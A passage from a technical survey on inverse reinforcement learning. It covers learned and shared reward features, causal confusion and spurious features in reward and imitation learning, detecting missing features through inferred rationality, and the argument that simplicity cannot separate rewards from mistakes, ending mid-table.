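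Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, compared six kinds of learned features. Their method used one demonstration of each of ten simulated movement tasks and tried to match the demonstration's feature expectations. Features trained to predict the next state worked best overall, and with them the method outperformed its rivals by 16%. Features trained to predict actions did about as well for some robots but poorly for a four-legged one, where even features from an untrained random network did well. They acknowledge that it is generally impossible to ensure that the features can express the expert's reward "without privileged information".

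### Pretrained vision and the number of demonstrations

Much recent work takes its features from large vision networks pretrained on general images, such as DINOv2. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a small network to predict rewards from the outputs of pretrained vision and language models. It learns from known reward functions, so it tests whether the pretrained features contain enough information to predict a reward, not whether demonstrations show which features matter.

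Two other papers from 2026 train policies instead of rewards, but their results bear on whether freezing features is safe. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), freezing DINOv2 lowered average success on a set of robot tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%. A randomly initialized network trained fully on the tasks reached 78.1%, so pretraining helped only if the features could adapt.

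*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested policies in houses whose appearance had changed. At the first level of change, one algorithm succeeded 72% of the time with frozen DINOv2 features, compared with 52% without pretrained features. Two other frozen encoders did worse than no pretraining, reaching at most 47% and 35%. A different algorithm reached 88% with DINOv2 features, down from 99% in the training house. A frozen encoder can improve generalisation, but pretraining alone is a poor predictor of whether it will.

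Methods for learning rewards reportedly differ widely in how many demonstrations they need. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that one method needs over 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks like folding a T-shirt, and that another needs demonstrations of 20 tasks in the target environment. Its own method is designed to work from a handful of demonstrations and to handle new variants of a task without retraining. The paper also warns that scores from vision-language models, which process both images and text, can fluctuate between consecutive robot states. These scores are useful for rough judgments but less reliable as step-by-step rewards.

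### Sharing features across experts

Pretraining relies on tasks that may have little to do with what experts want. Features can also be learned from a group of experts who care about the same things to different degrees. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) models expert k's reward as φ(s,a)·wᵏ, where all experts share the feature network φ and each expert has separate weights wᵏ.

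The method uses successor features, written ψᵏ(s,a), which are expert k's feature expectations after taking action a in state s. The value of that action to the expert is then ψᵏ(s,a)·wᵏ. Learning alternates between two steps:

1. Fit ψᵏ and wᵏ so that actions with higher values are exponentially more likely, as in the expert's demonstrations.
2. Fit the shared features so that φ(s,a) = ψᵏ(s,a) − γψᵏ(s′,a′) on average, where s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

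The second step works because a discounted total is what the expert collects now plus γ times the total from the next step onwards. If the total is 10 now and 9 at the next step, with γ = 0.9, the expert collects 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9 now.

Filos and colleagues assume that each demonstration is labelled with the expert who produced it, that all the experts act in the same environment, and that their mistakes follow the model in the first step. Under these assumptions, they prove only that the method finds features that explain the behaviour up to potential shaping. The learned features can also be invertible mixtures of the true ones, although a penalty on nonzero weights favours simpler descriptions.

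They tested the inferred rewards by training new agents on them. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs, as a share of what an agent trained on the true reward earned. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's actions without inferring a reward.

| Task | Shared features | GAIL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a roundabout | 92% | 77% | 81% |
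| Collecting coloured coins | 77% | 73% | 69% |
| Collecting fruit, from pixels | 35% | 31% | 37% |

In the coin task, the first three learned features responded mainly to red, green and yellow coins. Filos and colleagues then gave the learner four new combinations of coin preferences. After one episode, it earned the maximum reward on all four, while another imitation method still failed on three and needed up to 100 episodes. This shows that the features were useful, but it is weaker evidence about inferring rewards from behaviour, because the learner saw the actual rewards in that episode and only had to fit new weights to them. It had also received rewards of its own while learning the features.

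*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) applies the same division to people who rank pairs of responses. All users share one set of features and each has their own weights, so adding a user only requires learning new weights, and nobody has to put their criteria into words.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use data from other experts to fill gaps in each expert's demonstrations. For example, commuters have to find new routes when a train line closes. Each commuter has used only a few stations, but others have used the rest. The method represents each person's log action probabilities, relative to a reference action, as a weighted sum of a few shared functions. It then converts those functions into rewards.

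This works only if the commuters at each station differ enough in their preferences. If they all mind cost and crowding in the same ratio, their behaviour shows only the combined effect of the two. Tran and colleagues confirmed this by deleting data from the experts who contributed most to one such difference. The errors grew mainly in the direction of that difference, and removing the same amount of other data did less harm.

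With 128 experts and 500 decisions from each, learned rewards were compared with true rewards in states that the expert had never visited. The correlations were 0.88 in a driving simulation, 0.53 in a navigation task and 0.78 in a simulated recommendation service. Fitting each expert separately gave correlations of 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18.

Another test changed the recommendation service so that users ended up in unfamiliar states. Performance with the shared functions stayed roughly level, while performance with separate fits fell by 17.6 percentage points for every additional 10% of time spent in those states. All of these environments were synthetic. The method also assumes that a known average of the rewards in each state is the same for every expert. Even if the experts' rewards share a few features, the action probabilities may not have the simple structure the method needs, because planning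 turns rewards into probabilities nonlinearly.

### When several features fit equally well

A network that can represent many features can also represent many wrong explanations. Suppose the robot records metres, seconds near the laptop and turns, and that on each of the three routes the seconds and turns add up to three. With a weight of −1 per metre in each case, weights of −4 per second and 0 per turn then predict the same choices as 0 and +4, or −2 and +2. The learner's visits match the expert's under all of these weights, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't move from one set to another.

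The learned weights then depend on details unrelated to the expert. If all the weights start at zero, every update changes the weights on seconds and turns by equal and opposite amounts, and training ends at −2 and +2. If the robot instead records each turn as 90 degrees, the updates favour the feature with the larger numbers, and training ends at about −0.0005 per second, with nearly all of the preference on turning. In a deep network, the initial scale of the hidden units can have a similar effect.

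The difference matters in a new building where the robot can take either of two equally long corridors. One is straight and clear, and the other has three turns and passes near a laptop for two seconds. With weights of −2 per second near the laptop and +2 per turn, the robot scores the winding corridor 2 points higher, although the expert would lose 8 points by taking it.

More demonstrations of the same three routes cannot show whether the expert cares about turns or seconds, because the two coincide on those routes. Sharing features across experts does not help if they all use the same routes. A larger network does not help either, because it only adds more candidate features. Pretraining makes some features easier to use than others, but it does not indicate which one this expert cares about.

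Recent papers acknowledge this limitation. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes some existing methods as choosing arbitrarily among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers a distribution over rewards and states that the result depends on the prior and model family the user chooses. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) adds that when a feature varies across demonstrations, behaviour alone cannot show whether the person is indifferent to it or just did not emphasise it.

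Breaking the tie requires a different kind of information. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark the parts of the state that are irrelevant to an instruction, and needs up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that use language. The learner could also observe the expert in an environment where the features vary separately, such as the building with the winding corridor. Villin and colleagues choose environments that reduce uncertainty about the reward, which significantly cuts the number of demonstrations needed. But their learner starts with the right features, whereas one that trains its own would first have to learn to distinguish turns from time near a laptop.

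## When the learner relies on the wrong features

The robot that split the expert's preference between seconds and turns predicted every choice on the three routes correctly. Its mistake mattered only in a building where turning no longer meant avoiding a laptop. Turns are a spurious feature because they correlate with the reward in the training data but don't determine it. Time near the laptop is a causal feature, since changing it changes the reward.

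Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, draw this as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The causal features have arrows to the true reward, which has an arrow to a person's feedback. A spurious feature has no arrow to the reward, but it can still correlate with the causal features because something else affects both or because of how the data was collected. An unobserved feature, such as how full the cup is, may have an arrow to the true reward but cannot be an input to the learned one. The learner must work out which arrows exist using only the observed features and the feedback.

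### Why a reward can pass its tests and still fail

Researchers usually test a learned reward on data held back from training. If turning and avoiding laptops went together in the training data, they also go together in the held-out data, so this test can't detect that the learner has confused them.

Suppose a robot arm loses one point for every centimetre between its fingertip and a target. The learned reward includes this penalty but also adds 0.1 points per unit of spinning speed. In the data, distances range from 0 to 20 centimetres and speeds from 0 to 5, so spinning adds at most half a point. If distance and speed vary evenly and independently over these ranges, the learned reward ranks about 99% of pairs of states correctly. But the arm can reach a speed of 300, which adds 30 points. The learned reward therefore gives 10 points (−20 + 30) for spinning at full speed 20 centimetres from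 the target, and 0 for resting on the target.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the learned reward, so the policy moves towards states where a feature with a small incorrect weight takes extreme values. A learned reward that is rarely wrong in the test data can therefore score well and still produce a bad policy, because the policy depends on how large the error can get in any state the robot can reach.

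### Three tasks with accurate rewards and bad policies

Tien and colleagues found this pattern in simulated robots. Their learner used pairwise preferences instead of demonstrations. Each preference was a pair of trajectories with a label for the one that had the higher true reward. They made the trajectories by mixing random actions into a good policy. The largest training set had 52,326 pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

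| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score (45.0 against 3.4 for reaching). The reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in optimizing the learned reward, and the fault was in the reward itself.

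The reaching arm folded up and spun. Fast movement correlated slightly with reward in the training data, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed, and spinning let the arm move extremely fast. Joint angles and speeds don't affect the true reward in this task, and the policy improved as Tien and colleagues removed more of these features from the input.

Removing irrelevant features did not help in the feeding task because the problem came from a relevant one. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where this distance and the signed difference in position rise and fall together. The learned reward depended on the signed difference instead, so it kept increasing as the spoon passed the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

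They also hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. (The 97.3% is higher than the figure in the table, apparently because this reward model used a larger network.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same restricted view. The robot could therefore feed someone without observing the food, as long as its training reward accounted for spills. But the reward model needed to observe the food, because otherwise it could not represent what the preferences were based on.

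In the scratching task, the reward model had all the relevant measurements. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, far enough from its previous point of contact and without too much force. Increasing the number of training pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success only from 0% to 1.3%, and larger networks did not solve the task either. Performance improved drastically when the input included a feature for whether the robot had just scratched. A network can in principle represent this feature as a combination of the measurements, but here it did not learn to do so.

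Test accuracy was a poor predictor of policy performance. When the preference labels contained errors, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made performance even worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. The problem does not affect every task, though. For a simulated running robot whose true reward is mostly forward speed, the two larger training sets produced a roughly correct reward.

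These results apply only partly to learning from demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL lowers the reward for spinning if the learner's arm spins more than the expert's, so the learner's behaviour reveals some errors that a fixed set of comparisons would leave uncorrected. This correction stops when training ends, so the learned reward can still fail when someone reuses it elsewhere.

### Causal confusion in demonstrations

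Spurious features cause similar trouble for learners that copy actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving policies trained on the same demonstrations. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the demonstrations well but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the car brakes. This mistake, in which the learner treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause, is called causal confusion.

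*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapts the example to rewards. In this version, the learner assigns a positive reward to braking while the light is on, so the car has no reason to start braking for a pedestrian.

A learner can also wrongly rely on past actions. Suppose a driver presses or releases the brake once every 50 time steps. A policy that repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time, but if the car starts with the brake off, the policy will never brake. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in five simulated control tasks. The resulting policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or failed completely.

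In one driving experiment, a policy that knew the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that did not. But when the policies drove, the one with the extra information covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

Not everyone accepts the causal explanation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work attributes the failure to feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs. The two accounts are compatible, because this feedback breaks the correlation between the light and braking, which holds only while the expert drives.

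### When an expert who sees more can be imitated

The learner can ignore the dashboard light without doing any worse, because the driver never used it. Learning is harder when the expert relies on something the learner cannot observe. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a drone that films cars from above and cannot see their tail lights. In a simplified version of the example, Z is a fact about the traffic that both the driver and the drone can see, and L is whether the tail light ahead is on. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The right action, which earns 1 point, is to accelerate when Z and L are equal and to hold back otherwise.

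| Z | L (hidden from the drone) | Expert's action | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Accelerate | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Hold back | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Hold back | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Accelerate | 1 |

For either value of Z, the drone records the expert accelerating half the time. A policy that copies this frequency accelerates at random and earns 0.5 on average. Every other policy based on Z alone also averages 0.5, because L is equally likely to make any action right or wrong.

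Now suppose L influences the driver but has no effect on the reward. The copy still accelerates at random, but the tail light no longer determines whether that is right, so the copy earns as much as the expert. Zhang and colleagues prove the general condition. A causal diagram guarantees that imitation can work if and only if some set of variables the learner observes meets this requirement: once we know those variables, the expert's action is related to the reward only through the action's own effects. The learner should then copy how often the expert takes each action given those variables, and ignore the rest. (Without such a set, imitation may still be possible for particular probabilities.)

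A learner can match the expert less closely when it uses the wrong features. In a test based on highway recordings, the learner could also observe a neighbouring car's braking, which depended on the hidden tail light and on the weather. The weather also affected the reward. A learner that used the neighbour's braking made its own actions depend on the weather, which the expert's did not. The distance between its distribution of rewards and the expert's was 0.29, compared with 0.002 for a learner that ignored the neighbour.

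*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to a series of decisions. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) finds that inferring a reward does not avoid the problem. In its example, the right action depends on a car horn that the drone cannot hear. The expert always responds correctly, so every combination of action and visible traffic in the data has an average reward of 1. A constant reward fits the data perfectly, but it makes all policies look equally good. The learner gets a reward of 0.5, compared with the expert's 1.

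When a suitable set of variables exists, knowing something about the form of the reward can let the learner outperform the expert. Ruan and colleagues describe an expert who chooses at random between x = 0 and x = 1 and earns 0.5. The learner knows that the reward has the form αx + βz − γxz with 0 < α < γ, but not the values of α, β and γ. Choosing x = 1 instead of x = 0 changes the reward by α − γz, which is positive when z = 0 and negative when z = 1. The learner should therefore choose x = 1 only when z = 0, which earns 1 in their example. But someone who does not know the features will rarely know the form of the reward either.

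A larger test shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) trained simulated robots to walk through mazes. In the ant-robot mazes, the expert had its exact heading, while the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. In the humanoid mazes, the expert had data on its own motion, and the learner instead had a vibration sensor that tremors disturbed. The causal versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn, two methods related to IRL, left out the unreliable sensor. The table shows how often each robot reached its goal after the wind or tremors changed.

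| Maze | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Before the change, versions with and without the sensor did about equally well, so no test under the training conditions would have revealed the problem. But the causal methods left the sensor out because Tagor and colleagues supplied the causal diagram, so the results show how useful the diagram is but not how to obtain one. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that the causal structure these methods require may not be available.

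### Pulling correlated features apart

Without a diagram, the learner needs data in which the causal and spurious features vary separately. On the three routes, the expert's preference for the clear route over the equally long one past the laptop showed only that w_turns − w_seconds = 4. Suppose that in a second building the clear route has two fewer turns than the other, instead of two more, and the expert's preference is just as strong. Then −2w_seconds − 2w_turns = 8, so w_seconds + w_turns = −4. Solving both equations gives a weight of −4 for seconds and 0 for turns.

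In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates. In a grid world, it recovered every goal and most of the dangerous squares. The expert must be willing to demonstrate in whatever environment the learner picks. Varying only the starting conditions is easier. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) does this to decide which observations to hide from the learner, without a causal diagram or further questions to the expert. Its experiments cover only two simple tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with an arm.

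A learner that learns from preferences can choose which trajectories to compare. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this with an agent that carries a glass of water to a goal. The water is calm when the agent stands still, so a learner can mistake calm water for success. In a version with lava on the floor, choosing informative comparisons raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. The ordinary method's results varied widely over its five runs, depending on whether each run learned to treat calm water as the goal. Across all six tasks, the statistical evidence of improvement is modest.

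Another approach is to penalise rewards that rely on unstable correlations. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, point out that pooling demonstrations from different experts can make one expert's habits look like part of the task. They keep each expert's data separate and favour features whose values indicate expert-level behaviour in the same way for every expert. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did better when the environment's dynamics changed.

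The penalty can only remove a correlation that differs between experts, so it would not help if they all used the same three routes. Presumably, it could also discard a causal feature if experts really value that feature differently.

Recent work applies the same idea to reward models for language models, which may favour long answers because good answers in the data tend to be long. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a reward model's internal features into causal and non-causal ones and requires the reward to depend only on the causal ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) edits answers to change one relevant attribute at a time. If the original and edited answers are equally long, length cannot explain why one is better. The paper's theory assumes that relevant attributes do not affect spurious ones, which is doubtful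 for length, since making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer.

de Haan and colleagues let the learner experiment. They train one network to act on any subset of the observed features, then try out different subsets to find the one that works. In two simple control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. In the Atari game Pong, where the observations were images, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 numbers. That gives about a billion subsets, but the method avoids testing them all by estimating a separate score for each number.

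One version of the method judges these trials by the true total reward of each run, which someone learning a reward function doesn't have. The other uses the expert's answers about what to do in selected states, and it was ineffective on the Atari games. The method also works less well when single inputs mix causes with irrelevant information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that the tests used simplified environments with a deliberately added spurious feature. Its own method needs no experiments, but only because it assumes that the spurious feature is the previous action.

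As of November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* still describes causal confusion as unsolved. It reports that each form of it has needed its own fix or burdensome questions to the expert during training, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

People can also indicate the cause directly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always chooses a large red box over a small blue one. The choices could reflect a preference for size or for colour, but the comment "because it picks up the large box" shows that size is the reason. The method converts the comment into a direction in the space of learned features, then trains the reward so that differences along that direction explain the choice. It was up to 1.5 times as accurate as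 earlier methods when the correlations between features changed, and its policies for new tasks performed up to twice as well. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a person's gaze for a similar purpose.

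## Telling a missing feature from an expert's mistake

People vary the environment or ask the expert for reasons only if they already suspect that the learner's features are wrong. But a learner with the wrong features still returns a reward function that looks much like a correct one. One possible warning sign is that even the best reward function the learner can find explains the expert's behavior poorly.

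### Low confidence in every reward

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the inverse temperature β as a warning sign that a feature is missing. Most learners fix β in advance, but this one infers it together with the reward weights. If the learner has the right features, some set of weights makes the expert look reliable, and the inferred β is high. If an important feature is missing, the expert's choices may look haphazard under every set of weights, and then β is low for all of them.

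The learner starts with a probability b(w, β) for each combination of weights and β. After a demonstration τ, the new probability is proportional to

b(w, β) × exp(β w·φ(τ)) / Z(w, β).

The weights must have length 1, since behaviour determines only their product with β.

If the robot that records only the length of the three routes past the laptop assumes that shorter is better, its weight is −1 per metre and it gives route B a probability of 1/(2 + exp(2β)). This is 0.33 at β = 0, 0.11 at β = 1 and 0.002 at β = 3, so every trip by B is evidence for a lower β. If β = 0 and β = 1 start out equally likely, ten trips by B make β = 0 about 90,000 times as likely as β = 1. At β = 0 all weights predict the same behaviour, so the trips do not change the robot's beliefs about the weights, and it avoids learning a false weight but also learns nothing about the laptop.

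The warning disappears if the robot's hypotheses include a preference for long routes. A weight of +1 per metre with β = 2.65 matches the expert's average route length exactly, and that β is fairly high. Bobu and colleagues allowed only penalties in their tests, partly because of their trajectory-planning software.

A robot that allows that the expert may like long routes could still detect a problem by checking its predictions. It expects B and C equally often, so the probability of ten trips in a row by B would be about one in a thousand. But a robot that counts metres and turns would not detect a problem, because its false reward predicts every choice correctly.

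### Tests with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The learner had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

| What the participants tried to do | Did the learner have the feature? | What it inferred |
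|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Low β for some demonstrations, but high β on avoiding the laptop for others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

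In the third test, some participants happened to avoid the laptop while avoiding their own bodies. The learner then inferred the wrong reward with high confidence, as it might with any spurious feature.

The last test shows that β can be low even when no feature is missing. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the best movement was to drop straight to the table and then slide along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a mistake under this feature. They may have demonstrated badly, or the feature may have been a poor description of what people mean by "close to the table".

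Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. Here the learner has to respond quickly, so it estimates β from the push alone:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

In this formula, u is the push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of directions the person can push in, and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so it gives a high β. A sideways push that happens to lower the cup a little gives a low β, because the person was probably trying to change something else.

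Another 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks, two of which involved a feature it lacked. In those two, the robot ended up closer to the desired movement when it estimated β than when it treated every push as reliable. In the other two there was no significant difference. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at the task or at understanding what they wanted. One would expect this from a robot that ignores pushes its features cannot explain, because it avoids some errors but still lacks the feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest other responses to a low β, such as stopping to ask the person or switching to a larger set of possible rewards.

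A larger set of candidate rewards makes the warning of a missing feature less dependable, because the set is more likely to contain a reward that fits the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues say that the learner may then mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the demonstrations. They suggest collecting more data from more varied situations, so that a wrong reward eventually fails to fit some of it.

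### Asking about features that vary

A single β covers all features at once, so a low value gives no hint of where the trouble is. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own βᵢ, which represents how carefully the person attended to it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the person's behaviour. If the robot's distance from the laptop seems to have no influence, the person may not care about it (wᵢ = 0) or may not have been paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0). To find features that may need clarification, the method looks at how much each one varies between demonstrations. A person who is carefully keeping a cup upright will hold it at much the same angle every time, while a neglected feature will tend to vary more. The method has four steps:

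1. Simulate people who attend to different subsets of the features, and record how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they ignore it.
2. Compare these records with the real demonstrations to find the set of features that the person most probably neglected.
3. Name those features to the person, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and collect more demonstrations.
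4. Fit one set of weights to all the demonstrations, with a high βᵢ for the named features in the new ones and a low βᵢ for them in the old ones. For the other features, do the reverse.

Features that don't matter also vary a lot, so a language model first removes those that seem irrelevant to the task.

In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee across a cluttered table. Ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of four features, and the learner could request up to five more demonstrations. When one feature was neglected, asking about the feature the method had detected worked better than asking about random ones in all four cases. It worked almost as well as a version that was given the neglected feature. The advantage remained when two features were neglected, though it varied from pair to pair, and when four irrelevant objects were added. However, the simulated people behaved as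 the learner's model assumed, and real people may not.

The researchers then tested the requests, but not the detection step, on 12 people with a real robot. They told participants about all four goals in advance, and the explanation always named the right feature. The table shows the average change in reward after the new demonstrations, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst test trajectories.

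| Before giving new demonstrations, the participants | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Received no guidance | −0.018 |
| Watched the robot perform the task with its current reward | −0.016 |
| Heard which feature the robot was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Only the requests that named a feature improved the learned reward, but most of this benefit came from the last step of the method, the separate values of βᵢ. When the researchers treated all demonstrations equally, the named requests changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they used separate values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. A robot normally could not use separate values without naming a feature, because it would not know what people were attending to.

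The explanations changed how people behaved. Participants usually emphasised the feature they had heard about and let the other features vary more, whereas those who had watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But the explanations did not significantly reduce the effort people reported. Only five of the 12 participants preferred them, and another five preferred watching the robot, some because they found it easier to correct a movement they had seen.

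The method can only ask about features on its list of candidates, and it can overlook a spurious feature on that list. On the three routes, the expert makes three turns on 99.7% of trips, so the number of turns hardly varies. The robot would infer that the expert was carefully controlling the number of turns, and so would have no reason to ask about it. The method assumes that the features' amounts of variation are independent once we know which features the person attended to. That assumption is false here because turning is correlated with avoiding the laptop.

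It also assumes that attention stays the same throughout a session. An expert who is still learning the task might vary a lot at first and become consistent later. This variation would look much like neglect when measured over the whole session.

### Four explanations for one detour

Suppose route C is closed, the robot still measures only length, and the expert takes the 6-metre route B about 403 times for every trip on the 4-metre route A. At least four explanations predict exactly these odds.

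| Explanation | Reward | How the expert chooses | The expert would be best served by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing feature | −1 per metre, −4 per second near the laptop | β = 1 | B while the laptop is there, otherwise A |
| A taste for long routes | +3 per metre | β = 1 | B |
| A systematic mistake | −3 per metre | β = −1, so worse options are more likely | A |
| A careless habit | Anything | Takes B on 99.75% of trips regardless of the reward | Unknown |

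Moving the laptop would help identify an expert who was avoiding it, because that expert would switch to route A on about 88% of trips, while the other three would behave as before. But no change to the building can distinguish an expert who likes long routes from one who makes a systematic mistake, because the two have opposite rewards and opposite ways of choosing, which always lead to the same behavior.

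A missing feature can also look like random error, as when the expert avoids the laptop only if the cup is full. If the cup is full half the time, the robot would see the expert take route B on about 56% of trips and might conclude that the expert has almost no preference between the routes.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a faulty set of rewards from a faulty behaviour model. A low β is therefore a reason to investigate both.

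### Why simplicity does not separate reward from error

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails even if the learner knows exactly what the expert would do in every state. They split the explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into actions, mistakes included. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has five steps:

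1. Every reward fits the behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed actions.
2. No explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour.
3. Some useless explanations are almost as simple as the behaviour. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the observed actions. Another gives 1 point for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both parts of the second.
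4. Reversing the reward and the planner of any explanation adds very little to its length. The true explanation therefore has an opposite that is about equally simple.
5. The true explanation is considerably more complex than the behaviour, because it also specifies which actions were mistakes and how large those mistakes were.

If all five steps hold, a learner that prefers simple explanations will prefer useless ones to the true one. The consequences depend on which it picks. One would lead a robot to copy the expert in familiar situations but leave it without guidance in new ones. The zero reward would lead it to treat every outcome as equally good, and the opposite of the true explanation would lead it to work against the expert.

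Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward compatible with the expert's behaviour makes the robot's loss at least half the greatest loss possible under any reward and policy.

The argument has a technical weakness, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and all others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the highest-scoring action. What makes a language "reasonable" is still an open question. However, it is hard to see how anyone could design a language that favours the true explanation without already knowing a lot about that explanation.

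The fifth step is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's mistakes would have to include such details. They add that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and that a long search for a simple theory has failed. Someone could still find one. But the fourth step does not depend on the fifth, so even a very simple true explanation would have an equally simple opposite.

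Another reply is that many apparent mistakes may be sensible ways of using limited time and brainpower. If so, a theory of efficient thinking could supply the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann say this seems extremely difficult in practice. They also reject its assumption that people want roughly what evolution optimized for.

The most obvious objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann respond that people must therefore share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that they did not learn these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. Asking people to judge their own rationality doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because people's answers vary with details such as the order of the questions.

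The result applies to learners that assume nothing beyond simplicity, and even weak additional assumptions can rule out some of the bad explanations. If we assume that experts choose better options more often than worse ones, β cannot be negative, which rules out the systematic mistake in the table of four explanations. Standard IRL makes this assumption, but it does not distinguish the missing feature from the taste for long routes.

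### How much error a behaviour model tolerates

Standard methods avoid the general problem by fixing the behaviour model in advance, which raises the question of how accurate that model has to be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors the common models tolerate, given unlimited data. Its weaker standard of success requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and its stronger standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

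| The learner assumes that the expert | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
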